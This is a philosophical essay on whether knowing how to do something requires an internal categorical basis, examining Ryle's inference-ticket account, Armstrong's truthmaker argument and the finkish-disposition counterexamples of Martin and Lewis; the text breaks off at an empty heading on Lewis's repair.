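# Whether knowing how to do something requires an internal basis

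## What does it mean to say that knowing how has, or lacks, an internal basis?

Philosophers distinguish knowing how to do something, such as speak French or play chess, from knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy. They disagree about what knowing how is, including what must be inside a person who has it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle held that when we say someone knows how to do something, we are indicating what they would do, not reporting a condition inside them. Critics reply that a person who knows French must differ in some actual respect from a person who does not, even while both are asleep, and that this difference makes it true that the first person knows French. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have held since 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and they build on this view in *Skill* (2017).

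These three answers address different questions, and one can accept parts of all three without contradiction. Explaining why requires a few terms from the philosophy of dispositions.

### The terms

A pane of glass that never breaks can still be brittle, because it would break if a stone hit it. Brittleness is a *disposition*, a property that a thing has by being liable to respond in a certain way in certain conditions. That response, here the breaking, is the disposition's *manifestation*. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, uses "causal basis" for the properties of a fragile glass that are causally responsible for its shattering. A *categorical basis* is a causal basis that is not itself a disposition. For the glass, the usual candidate is its molecular structure.

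The hard part of that definition is the phrase "not itself a disposition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives roundness and having two arms as clear cases of categorical properties, but grants that it is unclear what such properties have in common. A traditional test looks at what a description commits the speaker to. Calling a glass brittle commits the speaker to a claim about what it would do if something hit it, while calling it round seems to involve no such claim. The philosopher D. H. Mellor objected in 1974 that even calling something triangular involves such a claim, since if someone correctly counted its corners, the result would be three. Elizabeth Prior replied that this holds only if "correctly" refers to the result. If it refers to the method, a thing could still be triangular in a world whose laws of nature made careful counting always go wrong.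 The clear cases are enough to start with, and most people in the dispute about knowing how would count the arrangement of someone's nerve cells among them.

In David Lewis's 1997 analysis of dispositions, slightly simplified, a thing is disposed to give response *M* in condition *C* if and only if it has an intrinsic property *B* such that, if *C* came about and the thing kept *B* for long enough, *C* and *B* would jointly cause it to give *M*. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings. So *B* is internal and a cause, but the analysis doesn't require it to be categorical. Someone could accept that every disposition has an internal basis in Lewis's sense and still think that some of those bases are further dispositions.

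A woman who knows French still knows it while she is asleep or on holiday in Japan. She shows this knowledge when she answers a question in French, follows a French film, winces at a noun given the wrong gender or corrects someone's translation. If knowing French is a disposition, it is a *multi-track* one, with many different manifestations in different conditions. Its categorical basis, if it has one, is presumably some structure in her brain left by years of lessons and conversation.

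*Knowing that* is knowledge of a fact. *Knowing how* is the knowledge people have when it is true to say that they know how to do something, but the English phrase covers more than philosophers are arguing about. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example from Ephraim Glick, in which a man has heard that he should jog three times a week to get in shape. In a sense he knows how to get in shape, even if he has never jogged. The dispute is about the kind of knowledge that a swimmer shows by swimming and a chess grandmaster shows by playing.

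### Five questions

Reference works usually split the debate in two. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* distinguishes the epistemological question of whether knowing how and knowing that are different kinds of knowledge from the psychological question of what kind of psychological state knowing how is. That division is sound, but it is too coarse for deciding whether knowing how has an internal basis, which involves at least five questions.

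| Question | What a yes amounts to | What a no amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the statement "she knows how" report a state? | Whoever makes the statement describes a condition that she is in. | The speaker does something else with it, such as entitle others to predict what she will do. |
| 2. Must some non-dispositional property make it true? | There is always a categorical basis, even if nobody has found it. | Knowing how could be a *bare disposition*, one with no distinct basis underneath. |
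| 3. Is knowing how identical with that property? | Knowing how and the basis are one property under two names. | The basis only grounds the knowing how: she knows how because she has the basis, but the two are distinct. |
| 4. Does it matter what kind of basis there is? | Some structures could yield the right performances without amounting to knowing how. | Any structure that yields the right performances will do. |
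| 5. Is the state knowledge of a fact? | *Intellectualism*: knowing how is a kind of knowing that. | *Anti-intellectualism*: it is an ability, a disposition or some other condition. |

Whether a statement that someone knows how to do something reports a state is a question about what speakers mean and do when they say it, while whether the knowledge must have a categorical basis is a question about the world. Cooks called sugar soluble long before anyone had a theory of molecules. They were not talking about molecules, yet sugar's molecular structure may well be what made their remarks true. So an argument about the meaning of "knows how" cannot show by itself that the knowledge has no such basis, and discovering a basis would not show that speakers had been referring to it all along.

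Only people who accept that knowing how has a basis face the question of whether the knowledge is identical with that basis. A glass and a china cup are both fragile, but their structures differ. If fragility is identical with the structure, then the glass and the cup do not strictly share a property, and "fragile" refers to one structure in the glass and another in the cup. If the structure only grounds the fragility, they can share it. *The Identity Theory* proposes that properties are identical when they make exactly the same causal contributions. Being water and being H₂O pass this test, but being flammable and being cube-shaped fail it because they contribute to different effects. For the woman who knows French, the test would compare everything her knowledge brings about with everything the structure in her brain brings about.

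One can deny that knowing how is knowledge of a fact without reducing it to behaviour. John Bengson and Marc Moffett do so, holding that a person who knows how to do something is acquainted with a way of doing it and grasps a correct and complete conception of that way. They take this to be a mental condition, whereas the account usually associated with Ryle is dispositional. In *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, Small argues that Ryle was mainly interested in explaining action, and that later writers have misread his argument as one about kinds of knowledge.

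### Two senses of "state"

Much of the dispute turns on the word "state", which the participants use in two ways.

In a *thin* sense, a state is any property that lasts, such as the brittleness of a glass or a person's being in debt. A man in debt is still in debt while he sleeps, and the debt explains some of what happens to him, but no examination of his body would reveal it. In a *thick* sense, a state is an internal condition that causes behaviour, such as a fever or the tension in a wound spring.

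Hardly anyone denies that knowing how is a state in the thin sense, since people acquire it, keep it for years and sometimes lose it. Ryle writes that "to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state". This is absurd if "state" has its thin sense, because brittleness lasts, but it makes sense if "state" means something more than a lasting disposition. Later in *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle also says that inclinations such as ambition and loyalty to a party "are not occurrences or states at all", although a person may have both for most of his life.

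Stanley and Williamson disagree with Ryle less than their wording suggests. They call skill at scoring in basketball a "standing state", and ask how else one could explain the salaries of professional players. But a club pays for something that lasts from one match to the next, and that is a state in the thin sense. They describe the standing state as a disposition to know the facts that matter for scoring. They decline to assume any analysis of dispositions, and they mention the bases of dispositions only in a note, where they say that *if* bases individuate dispositions, then a new disposition to know need not be a disposition to know new things. Ryle could therefore be right to reject an inner condition behind the skill even if Stanley and Williamson are right that the skill persists. Their disagreement is about the part that knowledge of facts plays in skilled action.

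The ambiguity also hides a missing premise in one common argument. The argument is that a woman who knows French still knows it when she is asleep, so she is in some state, so something inside her is ready to cause her use of French when she wakes. The first inference needs only the thin sense of "state". The second needs the thick sense and a further premise, perhaps that a lasting difference between two people in what they would do always has a cause inside them. That premise may be true, and many philosophers find it obvious, but it does not follow from the fact that she knows French while asleep.

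Even a thick state need not be categorical, since an internal condition that causes behaviour might itself be a disposition. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, because even the spin, charge and mass of physics appear to be dispositional, as Mumford (1998) points out in *Dispositions*.

### One ending, two players

Suppose that two members of a chess club, Vera and Tomas, each reach an ending with a rook and a pawn against a rook, and win it with the same moves. Their moves alone are little evidence that they know how to win it. Ryle describes a drunkard who happens to make the one move that wrecks the opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck, because most of his other moves break the rules or have no point, and because he could not explain the move and would be unlikely to repeat it. Vera and Tomas, however, could each win the ending again, against a different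 defence. Vera learned it from a manual and can state the principle. Tomas picked it up by watching others, as Ryle thought a boy could pick up the whole game without ever hearing the rules, and cannot state any principle. Everyone in the club says that both know how to win it.

Suppose the club members are reporting a state, which Vera and Tomas already had at breakfast, before either touched a piece. If "state" is meant in the thin sense, this leaves open whether anything categorical underlies what they would do at the board.

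Suppose next that a neurologist finds a categorical structure in Vera's brain and one in Tomas's that cause their winning moves. The captain who picked them both for the team on the ground that they know how to win rook endings may still have been telling the club only what to expect of them, and nothing about their brains. The neurologist also has not shown that the knowledge is identical to the structure. If Vera's structure differs from Tomas's, a defender of identity has to say that "knows how to win this ending" picks out a different property in each of them. Someone who prefers grounding can say that they know how to do the same thing and that different structures account for it.

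Either way, we still have to ask what sort of structure would count. Suppose Tomas's works like a list, with a reply stored for each position that could arise in the ending, while Vera's works out the reply from a few principles. Some people will feel that Tomas has only the results of knowing how, not the knowledge itself. Others will say that anyone who wins the ending against every defence knows how to win it, and that how they do it is a question for neurologists. Someone who identifies knowing how with its basis can take either side, because the identity claim does not settle which bases qualify.

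Even if everyone agreed that only a structure like Vera's qualifies, they could still disagree about whether to call it knowledge of a fact. Vera's ability to state the principle doesn't settle this, because an anti-intellectualist can say that she knows the principle in addition to knowing how to win. An intellectualist can say that Tomas also knows a fact, namely that *this* is a way to win, but has no words for it.

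Even if the intellectualist is right, the question of the basis may remain open, because knowledge of a fact may itself be a capacity. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, asks whether factual knowledge is a capacity or "something categorical". Ryle took it to be a capacity, roughly to act and react in the light of the fact. John Cook Wilson, an Oxford philosopher of the generation before, thought that the knowledge a person keeps while asleep is a capacity for conscious awareness of the fact. If either was right, Vera and Tomas could both know a fact about rook endings, and whether that knowledge needs a categorical basis would be as open as it was for the brittle glass.

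## What did Ryle say that dispositional statements report?

In the second chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle explains dispositions with brittle glass, soluble sugar and his own smoking. To call Ryle a habitual smoker is to say that he is prone to smoke when he isn't eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending a funeral. It doesn't follow that he is smoking now. Ryle says that a thing with a dispositional property is *liable* to enter some state, or to change in some way, if the right condition arises. In the same sentence, he says that having such a property "is not to be in a particular state".

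The word "state" appears in both halves of Ryle's statement. In the second half, it plainly means the manifestation of the disposition, such as lying in pieces or smoking a pipe. If it means the same in the first half, Ryle is saying that a brittle glass need not be in pieces and a smoker need not be smoking. Nobody would dispute that, and it has no bearing on whether the glass has a molecular structure that makes it brittle.

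Ryle goes further in the fifth chapter, where he writes that dispositional statements report no states of affairs at all, whether observable or not. "They narrate no incidents," he says. This is harder to accept, because "John Doe knows French" looks like a report about John Doe, and a true one if he does know French. Ryle's account of what speakers do with such a sentence starts from the laws of nature.

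### A ticket for John Doe

Suppose a bacteriologist has established a law that a certain disease goes with a certain kind of bacterium. When she sees a patient with the disease, she can predict what she will find under the microscope, explain the disease by the bacteria, and cure it by killing them. Ryle calls the law an *inference-ticket*, and more exactly a season ticket, because it entitles its holder to move from asserting some facts to asserting others as often as she likes. A student who could recite the law but never made such moves would not have learned it.

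In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) had already distinguished knowing a fact from being able to move from one fact to another. He borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll about a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still cannot see that the conclusion follows, and adding another premise about that one would not help either. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference, and that learning more facts does not amount to having this ability.

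"John Doe knows French" is not a law, since it mentions one man, but it resembles a law in being open, which means that it concerns no particular conversation or date. Ryle therefore treats it, like a law, as a ticket for making inferences. Someone who knows that John Doe knows French can predict that he will understand a telegram in French when it arrives, or conclude that he made sense of one he has already read. She can also explain why he laughed at a remark that puzzled everyone else in the room, and she can change what happens by passing him the telephone when the caller speaks only French. Ryle distinguishes holding the ticket, which is knowing that John Doe knows French, from travelling with it, which is expecting him to understand this telegram. If John Doe then talks to the caller in French, the conversation *satisfies* the statement, much as a particular case satisfies a law. But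 someone who says that John Doe knows French is not reporting that conversation, since the statement was true before the telephone rang.

For Ryle, the statement "John Doe knows French" supports only loose inferences about what he will do. We don't withdraw it because he fails to reply in French while he is asleep, drunk or in a panic, or because he mistranslates a highly technical treatise. We expect him to cope fairly well with most ordinary tasks in French, and Ryle thinks "knows French" is no less useful for being vague.

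These tickets can also expire, as when rubber loses its elasticity. Ryle compares such changes to a rule of cricket that is in force only for a trial period. The logician Peter Geach mocked the idea in 1957. *Ryle's Behaviorism* (Place, 1999) recounts his objection that, on this view, someone who says that the rubber has begun to lose its elasticity is talking about the expiry of a ticket and not about a change in the rubber. The objection has some force, because cricket's authorities can end a rule by deciding to, but a ticket about rubber expires only because the rubber has changed.

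Ryle can grant this, since he thinks such statements are true or false. But then their truth depends on the state of the rubber, at least in the thin sense in which being in debt is a state. Julia Tanney, who wrote the commentary in the 2009 edition of *The Concept of Mind*, gives a softer version of his claim in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*. On her account, Ryle thinks a sentence can be true or false, and can even count as stating a fact, while its primary role is something else. This is partly why she finds it hard to class him either with philosophers who think such sentences describe reality or with those who deny it.

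### The rails

Ryle expects the objection that a sleeping man can't know French unless something hidden is going on in him while he sleeps.

Ryle first considers the same objection about causal laws. Some people think that a bacteriologist could not infer bacteria from a disease unless an invisible bond connected the two, just as a train could not run between towns without rails. Ryle replies that the only reason anyone can give for believing in the bond is that it entitles us to infer the bacteria from the disease, which we had assumed all along we were entitled to do.

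He then turns to wires that conduct electricity and people who know French, and extracts three concessions from anyone who posits hidden goings-on inside them. The first is that we often know that a wire conducts, or that someone knows French, without having discovered any such goings-on. The second is that discovering them would be useful only because it would entitle us to make the predictions and explanations that we make already. The third is that the believer in hidden goings-on infers them from the fact that we can make those predictions and explanations. A regress follows, which one can set out like this:

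1. An inference from one fact to another is legitimate only if some further fact, a rail, connects them.
2. The inference from "John Doe has received a telegram in French" to "he will understand it" is legitimate, so there is a rail, perhaps a process going on inside him.
3. The only ground for believing in this process is that the inference about the telegram is legitimate.
4. Belief in the process therefore rests on a second inference, from the legitimacy of the inference about the telegram to the existence of the process.
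5. By step 1, the second inference needs a rail of its own, and the only ground for believing in that one will be that the second inference is legitimate. The same goes for every rail after it.

The regress stops if the second inference is legitimate without a rail, but then it is hard to see why the inference about the telegram would need one.

### A basis under the microscope

Suppose a neurologist finds a structure in John Doe's brain that French speakers have and other people lack, and suppose people lose their French when it is damaged. The regress does not start in this case, because it lacks steps 1 and 3. Step 3 is false of the structure, since the neurologist found it by looking. She doesn't need step 1 either, since she can agree that John Doe's friends were fully entitled to their predictions about telegrams before anyone had heard of the structure.

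The second concession fails as well. A process posited only to justify our predictions would add nothing to them, but the neurologist could use the structure to predict which injury would take away John Doe's French and leave his English, which his friends could not do. Place quotes a similar complaint from Geach about magnets. Geach says a physicist would be impatient with anyone who asked why she should look for an actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, when she could just say that certain conditionals become true of iron after certain treatment. Place thinks this is no objection to Ryle, who was analysing what dispositional statements mean and had no wish to replace physics. That is a fair defence of most of what Ryle says about dispositions, but not of the second concession, where he does make a claim about what investigators would gain by looking inside.

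In Ryle's picture, the structure in John Doe's brain would be another station, not a rail. It would be like the bacteria that a bacteriologist sees through her microscope, which are at one end of her journey. A law connecting the structure with speaking French would be another ticket. Ryle's argument about rails would still apply if someone insisted that an unobservable bond must tie the structure to the French.

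A harder case is someone who has not looked inside John Doe but is sure that there is something to find. Her reason might be that investigators who looked for a difference between brittle and tough glass, or between magnetised and plain iron, found one. This is an ordinary argument from other cases, and its strength depends on how closely a man who knows French resembles glass and iron. It does not assume that every legitimate inference needs a rail, so the regress is not an objection to it. Ryle does remove one bad reason for believing in a basis, which is that without one we would have no right to say that John Doe knows French.

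### Why knowing how is not a habit

Ryle does not think that knowing how is much like conducting electricity. He starts from the point that a single performance shows little, since an unintelligent one can look and sound just like an intelligent one. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which it follows. A boy who is thinking about cricket may answer a multiplication problem by rote and give the same correct answer as a boy who works it out. A child who has never heard the rules of chess may happen to make a legal move with his knight.

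Ryle argues against explaining intelligent acts by a private act of thinking behind them, because that act could itself be clever or stupid, so explaining it would require another private act, and so on. He looks instead at what else the performer does and would do. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye through skill rather than luck, he can get on or near it again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, the next few will probably get closer to the centre. He checks his breathing before he fires, and he can tell his neighbour what allowance to make for the wind. No single sign shows that he knows how to shoot, but Ryle thinks that a modest collection of them usually puts it beyond reasonable doubt.

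The spectators judge the drunkard at the chessboard in the same way. They look at his other moves, but they also assume that he would not applaud his lucky move if another player made it, and that he could not describe the threat to his King. These tests concern his grasp of the game more than his play. A boy who knows how to play also shows it by the moves he avoids and by protesting when an opponent breaks the rules, and he may do this even after he has forgotten how to state the rules.

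Ryle says that knowing how is not a single-track disposition, meaning that it can be exercised in many different ways. Brittle things show their brittleness in nearly the same way each time. Hard things resist deformation, but they also give out a sharp sound when struck, hurt people who bump into them and make balls bounce. To show the particular pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to describe what her heroine did, said, thought and felt in many different situations, because no one type of reaction would have captured it. Small stresses how wide a range of activities Ryle counts as exercises of the same skill, where one might have expected several related abilities. A pianist exercises her skill when she plays, but also when she hears what is wrong with someone else's playing, practises a difficult bar or corrects a pupil.

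Knowing how must differ from other dispositions in more than its number of tracks, since hardness also has many tracks and is not a kind of knowledge. Ryle also considers how people acquire and use skills. A recruit learns to slope arms by drill, repeating the same motions until he can do them without thinking, and each performance is then a copy of the one before. Marksmanship and map-reading take training, which includes much drill but also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. Someone walking along a pavement needn't think about his steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, tests his footing and prepares for emergencies. He is inclined not to repeat his mistakes, and if a new trick works he keeps it and tries to improve on it. His earlier performances modify later ones, so he is still learning as he walks.

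Several readers have found this contrast too neat. Small points out that Ryle classes both sloping arms and smoking as habits, although the first is an ability and the second a tendency. Smoking is also not single-track, since smokers buy cigarettes and hunt through their pockets for them. The contrast also seems to make a history of learning necessary for skill. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, consider a clown who can trip brilliantly on purpose at his first attempt, and so has the skill without having had to learn it. They answer on Ryle's behalf that a skill is something about which it makes *sense* to ask "How did you learn to do that?", even if someone occasionally replies that he didn't have to. This answer accommodates the clown but is circular, since Ryle's notion of learning already involves the judgement and intelligence that it was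 supposed to explain. They accept the circularity because they don't think Ryle was trying to reduce skill to anything more basic.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, argues that Ryle's dichotomy rests on an ambiguity and disappears once we separate two senses of "automatically". We say that people act automatically to explain how they succeed without paying attention, as when a typist hits the right keys while talking. We also say it to explain why something went wrong, as when a man who has moved house drives to his old address.

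Ryle's example of the marksman suggests a distinction between skill and mere routine that one could still keep. The marksman adjusts to the wind and corrects his next shot, and a man with a mere routine does neither. That difference remains even if the marksman breathes and pulls the trigger as automatically as the typist moves his fingers. Ryle has no reason to deny this, since the boy in his chess example soon keeps to the rules without thinking of them.

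### "Because it was brittle"

If we ask why a glass broke, one answer is that a stone hit it and another is that it was brittle. The first reports an earlier event that caused the breaking. The second says that the glass was the kind of thing that would break if something like that happened to it, and reports no further event. Ryle thinks that we explain intelligent actions in something more like the second way. When we say that the soldier hit the target because he is a good shot, we are saying that his hit was the kind of thing to expect of him, not describing an inner event that preceded the shot.

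Geach thought such explanations empty. He compared them to the one given by the doctor in Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire*, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. Place answers that the doctor's mistake lies in what he is trying to explain. If we ask why a particular patient fell asleep after dinner, we learn something from hearing that his wine contained opium, which has this power, since he might have been merely tired or bored. We learn nothing from the same answer if we ask why opium in general puts people to sleep. Ryle avoids the doctor's mistake because he uses brittleness to explain a particular breaking.

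By the same reasoning, "because he knows French" explains why John Doe laughed at a French joke, and rules out that he was only laughing along with the others. It doesn't explain how he comes to understand French jokes. An explanation of that would have to describe his lessons or his brain, and Ryle's account allows either.

Ryle also denies that someone who says "because it was brittle" is giving a cause. Place traces this denial to the assumption that only events can be causes, which he rejects. If the glass had been less brittle, it would have survived the stone. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred, the brittleness was a cause, a standing condition already present when the stone triggered the breaking. Place seems right about this, but his correction changes little in Ryle's account. Citing the brittleness is still different from citing the stone,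 because it gives a standing condition rather than the trigger. It also doesn't follow from brittleness being a cause that it is identical to the molecular structure of the glass. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong took the further step of identifying the two in 1968.

### Did Ryle deny that there are bases?

In *Know How* (2011), Stanley says that Ryle's picture "involves ungrounded dispositions", or bare ones. He also says it is no more plausible to doubt that categorical properties of the mind or brain explain how a person behaves than to doubt that categorical properties of a glass explain its fragility. If Stanley is right about Ryle, then Ryle thought that people can know how to do things without any non-dispositional basis, and the neurologist's discovery would refute Ryle in John Doe's case. Alternatively, Ryle may have denied only that we *mention* a basis when we say that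 someone knows how to do something.

Place takes the second view. He says Ryle was concerned with the meaning of dispositional statements and left scientists to explain the dispositions. But in 1995 the philosopher C. B. Martin told Place that he had discussed the matter with Ryle in 1953, and that Ryle had endorsed a view held by his Oxford colleague H. H. Price. Price held that dispositional properties need not all have a categorical basis, and that some mental dispositions may be "ultimate". Martin was recalling a conversation from more than forty years earlier, and Place grants that nothing Ryle published commits him to the view. Even if Martin remembered it accurately, Ryle agreed only that some dispositions might lack a basis, not that knowing French is one of them.

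Bäckström and Gustafsson draw the same distinction. On their reading, Ryle would happily admit that we may discover all sorts of connections between people's dispositions and facts about their brains. He objects only to the assumption that a categorical property *must* correspond to each dispositional statement. They also think he had a special reason to doubt that a basis would explain much about skill. Because the exercises of a skill are so varied, Bäckström and Gustafsson find it unclear what it would be to identify one state responsible for them all. And if someone's state already determined his response, he would seem to have no need of judgement.

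The point about judgement is unconvincing. Even if a structure in the marksman's brain determines what he will do when the wind rises, he might still be judging the wind, because that structure could be what enables him to judge it. Ryle himself says something close to this in a passage that Place quotes, where he says that a golfer's shot can conform to the laws of ballistics and the rules of golf and also be elegant.

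Small also objects to Stanley's claim that Ryle thinks of knowing how as a non-propositional mental state that guides what we do. According to Small, Ryle's main target in these chapters is the idea that a bodily movement has no intelligence of its own and gets it from an inner mental cause. Replacing an inner state of knowing that with an inner state of knowing how keeps this idea. Small adds that automatic mechanisms will no doubt have a place in the neurophysiology of action, but he reads Ryle as denying that they belong in a philosophical account of what makes an action intelligent.

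Tanney makes a related complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. She says that asking which mental state separates the intelligent from the unintelligent begs the question against Ryle, because "knows how" and "knows that" are not names for states. Her example is her puppy, who has learned to sit on command. We can say that he knows how to sit when she tells him to, or that he knows that he should, but in this context the two sentences mean the same thing, and nobody would credit him with two kinds of knowledge.

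Her example is good evidence that we can't infer which inner states exist from the phrases people use. It doesn't settle whether a few days of training produced some lasting structure in Rasteau that explains his sitting. Glass has a structure that makes it brittle, even though "brittle" isn't the name of that structure.

Stanley also takes Ryle to identify each mental capacity with a long and complicated set of purely physical behavioural dispositions. Bäckström and Gustafsson trace this reading partly to a misquotation. Ryle writes that "this point" is what people ordinarily express by saying that someone who acts intelligently is thinking what he is doing. Stanley replaces "this point" with "the intellectualist point", so that Ryle appears to be stating his opponents' view. The point is Ryle's own, and he illustrates it with a clock that keeps good time and a circus seal that performs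 its tricks perfectly. Both meet certain standards, whereas an intelligent person *applies* standards and tries to get things right. The purely physical reading also fits badly with Ryle's list of the ways people exercise their knowledge, which includes hearing words in one's head and seeing pictures in the mind's eye.

On the question of bases, Ryle's text supports Stanley's critics. Ryle attacks "ghostly processes", "occult causes" and goings-on behind the scenes, and an arrangement of nerve cells is none of these. When he says of judging the marksman that "our inquiry is not into causes", he is setting causes aside, not denying that there are any. Perhaps the best evidence is that he says the same about John Doe's French as about a wire's ability to conduct electricity. If he were denying that John Doe's French has a basis, he would also be denying that anything in the structure of the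 metal explains why it conducts. That would have been a very surprising claim in 1949, and he gives no argument for it.

Two passages suggest the opposite. One is the careless second concession, which would make research into how metals conduct pointless if Ryle meant it to cover physical structures. In the other, he says there need be no physiological difference between a man described as gabbling and another described as talking sense. But he compares this to describing one bird as flying south and another as migrating, so he seems to mean what each man is doing at the time, not what lasts in him between conversations.

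So Ryle doesn't deny that there are bases. He denies that we mention them, and he also holds that someone who says "John Doe knows French" is not reporting a state of affairs of any kind. His reason is that stating facts and licensing inferences are different jobs. They are, but one sentence can do both, and Ryle himself gives examples. He calls "the bird is migrating" a *mongrel categorical*, which, as Bäckström and Gustafsson explain, describes what the bird is doing now and also explains and predicts its behaviour. Similarly, a speaker who says "John Doe knows French" can presumably tell us something about him while also entitling us to expect him to understand the telegram.

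## Must every disposition have a categorical basis?

If the sentence "John Doe knows French" describes John Doe, then presumably something about him makes it true. David Armstrong turned this thought into an argument against Ryle, and he meant it to apply to every disposition, from the brittleness of glass to a person's beliefs. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he held that saying an object has a disposition implies that it is in some non-dispositional state that is responsible for what it does under the right conditions. He thought we could be sure that this state exists even if we have no idea what it is.

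### Two glasses on a shelf

Imagine two glasses that look the same. One is ordinary, and the other comes from a factory that toughens its glass by heating it. Nothing has ever struck either of them. Armstrong's reasoning about such a pair goes like this:

1. The ordinary glass is brittle now, and the toughened glass is not.
2. So it is true of the ordinary glass, and false of the toughened one, that it would break if a stone hit it.
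3. Whenever a statement is true but might have been false, something in the world makes it true.
4. No breaking makes this statement true, because neither glass has broken and perhaps neither ever will.
5. So something about the ordinary glass as it is now makes the statement true, and the toughened glass lacks it.
6. This something is not a disposition.
7. So the brittleness of the ordinary glass has a categorical basis.

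A statement's *truthmaker* is whatever makes it true. In a 1969 paper, Armstrong stated the general principle in step 3. He complained that Ryle had left dispositions to "hang on the air" by naming no truthmakers for dispositional statements.

Someone could accept the first five steps and still reject step 6. Thompson (2003), in *Objections to Dispositional Bases*, traces the difficulty to the word "actual". Armstrong says the world can contain nothing beyond what is actual. If "actual" means existing now, this is hard to deny, but the brittleness of the glass exists now too. Armstrong's principle would exclude dispositions only if "actual" meant free of anything merely possible, and an opponent has no reason to grant that. Thompson adds that Armstrong recognised in a later paper that his arguments for bases leave open whether the bases are also dispositional.

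One might defend step 6 by saying that citing the glass's brittleness doesn't explain what makes the glass brittle. That seems right, but the explanation could be another disposition rather than something categorical. For example, cracks might spread more readily from the surface of the ordinary glass than from that of the toughened one.

### Does every truth need a truthmaker?

A follower of Ryle can object earlier, at step 3. Amie Thomasson, in *A Materialist Reconception of the Mind*, argues that Armstrong missed Ryle's central suggestion that talk about the mind can serve purposes other than description. Armstrong assumed that if such talk does not describe immaterial inner states, it must describe physical ones. She thinks he overlooked talk that licenses inferences, as Ryle's inference-tickets do, and talk we use to justify an action or hold back a commitment.

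Thomasson's main example is talk about how things look. A salesman who has called a tie green may retreat to saying that it *looks* green. On an account she takes from Wilfrid Sellars, he is withholding a claim about the tie, so that nobody can blame him if a customer takes it outside and thinks it is blue. On this account he isn't reporting a green item in his mind, so it would be a mistake to look for one.

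Glasses are a harder case for her than ties. Suppose that calling a glass brittle only licenses us to expect it to break. We would be right to expect this of the ordinary glass and wrong to expect it of the toughened one, and we can still ask why. We can then restate Armstrong's argument without any premise about statements. If two things would respond differently to the same blow, they must already differ in some way, and the difference can't be the blow or the breaking, since neither has happened.

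This version rests on a premise about causes, and the best support for that premise is science's record with cases like magnetised iron. Geach remarked that if there were no reason to expect such differences, the success of science so far would be mere luck. Place calls this a devastating answer to Price's suggestion that some mental dispositions are ultimate. The record is good evidence that there is usually a difference to find, but it doesn't follow that there must always be one, or that what physicists find is never a disposition.

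One can also accept truthmakers but reject step 6, as Mellor (2015) does in *Truthmaking vs Physicalism*. Mellor agrees with Armstrong, against Ryle, that beliefs and desires are real states that cause what we do. For example, he walks to his local pub because he wants lunch and believes that the pub is open. But he denies that dispositions need non-dispositional bases, and he thinks the truthmaker for the claim that he believes the pub is open is just his believing it. A brain state could not be that truthmaker on its own, he argues, because which brain state goes with the belief depends on his other brain states. So being in that one state does not guarantee that he has the belief.

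A physicalist could reply that the truthmaker is the condition of the whole brain, not one state within it. Mellor's argument is less effective against this reply, but a physicalist who makes it must give up Armstrong's hope of identifying each belief with its own brain state.

### The simple conditional analysis

Ryle explained dispositions by what things would do, and this suggests a definition that mentions no basis at all. On the *simple conditional analysis*, where *M* is a response and *C* a condition:

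*x* is disposed at time *t* to give *M* in *C* ⟺ (*x* is in *C* at *t* □→ *x* gives *M*)

The box and arrow stand for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". So a glass is brittle now if and only if it would break if something struck it now. If the analysis is correct, we can explain completely what "brittle" means without mentioning molecules, even if all brittle things have a molecular basis.

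C. B. Martin's counterexample to the equivalence circulated by word of mouth for years before he published it in 1994. It involves a wire attached to a device called an *electro-fink*, which detects when a conductor touches the wire. On the device's normal setting, the wire is dead, but the device makes it live the moment a conductor touches it and dead again when the contact ends. On the reverse setting, the wire is live, but the device makes it dead the moment a conductor touches it.

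| Setting | Is the untouched wire live? | Would current flow if a conductor touched it? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | Yes |
| Reverse | Yes | No |

A live wire is disposed to pass current to a conductor that touches it. The truth of the conditional "if a conductor touches the wire, current will pass to it" is not enough for the wire to have this disposition, since on the normal setting the conditional is true although the wire is not live. Nor is it necessary, since on the reverse setting the wire is live although the conditional is false.

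Place doubts that the device is possible. He asks how it could detect contact without a current, which would flow only if the wire were already live, and how it could switch the wire without delay. If the wire on the reverse setting stayed live for even a moment after contact, some current would flow and the conditional would be true after all.

David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, removes this difficulty with two changes. He lets the device be quick rather than instantaneous, and he counts only a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone as the response. An electro-fink on the reverse setting is then a sensitive circuit-breaker. When the conductor touches a live wire, current begins to flow, but the device cuts it off before anyone dies. Lewis calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish when put to the test, in time to prevent its own manifestation.

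One might still say that the wire and the circuit-breaker form a single system, which isn't disposed to electrocute anyone. Lewis answers with a sorcerer who has resolved to make one particular glass unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. Until then he does nothing to it, and the glass is exactly like the others from the same production line. Those are fragile, so Lewis concludes that this one is too. He relies on the principle that things that are exactly alike in themselves, and subject to the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions.

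Place defends the conditional differently. He argues that when we say a live wire would pass current if a conductor touched it, we mean that it would do so *other things being equal*, which requires that no electro-fink be present. People do use such conditionals this way. But Martin had already warned that the phrase makes the definition circular, because what has to stay equal turns out to be the wire's dispositions, which we were supposed to be defining.

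### Lewis's repair

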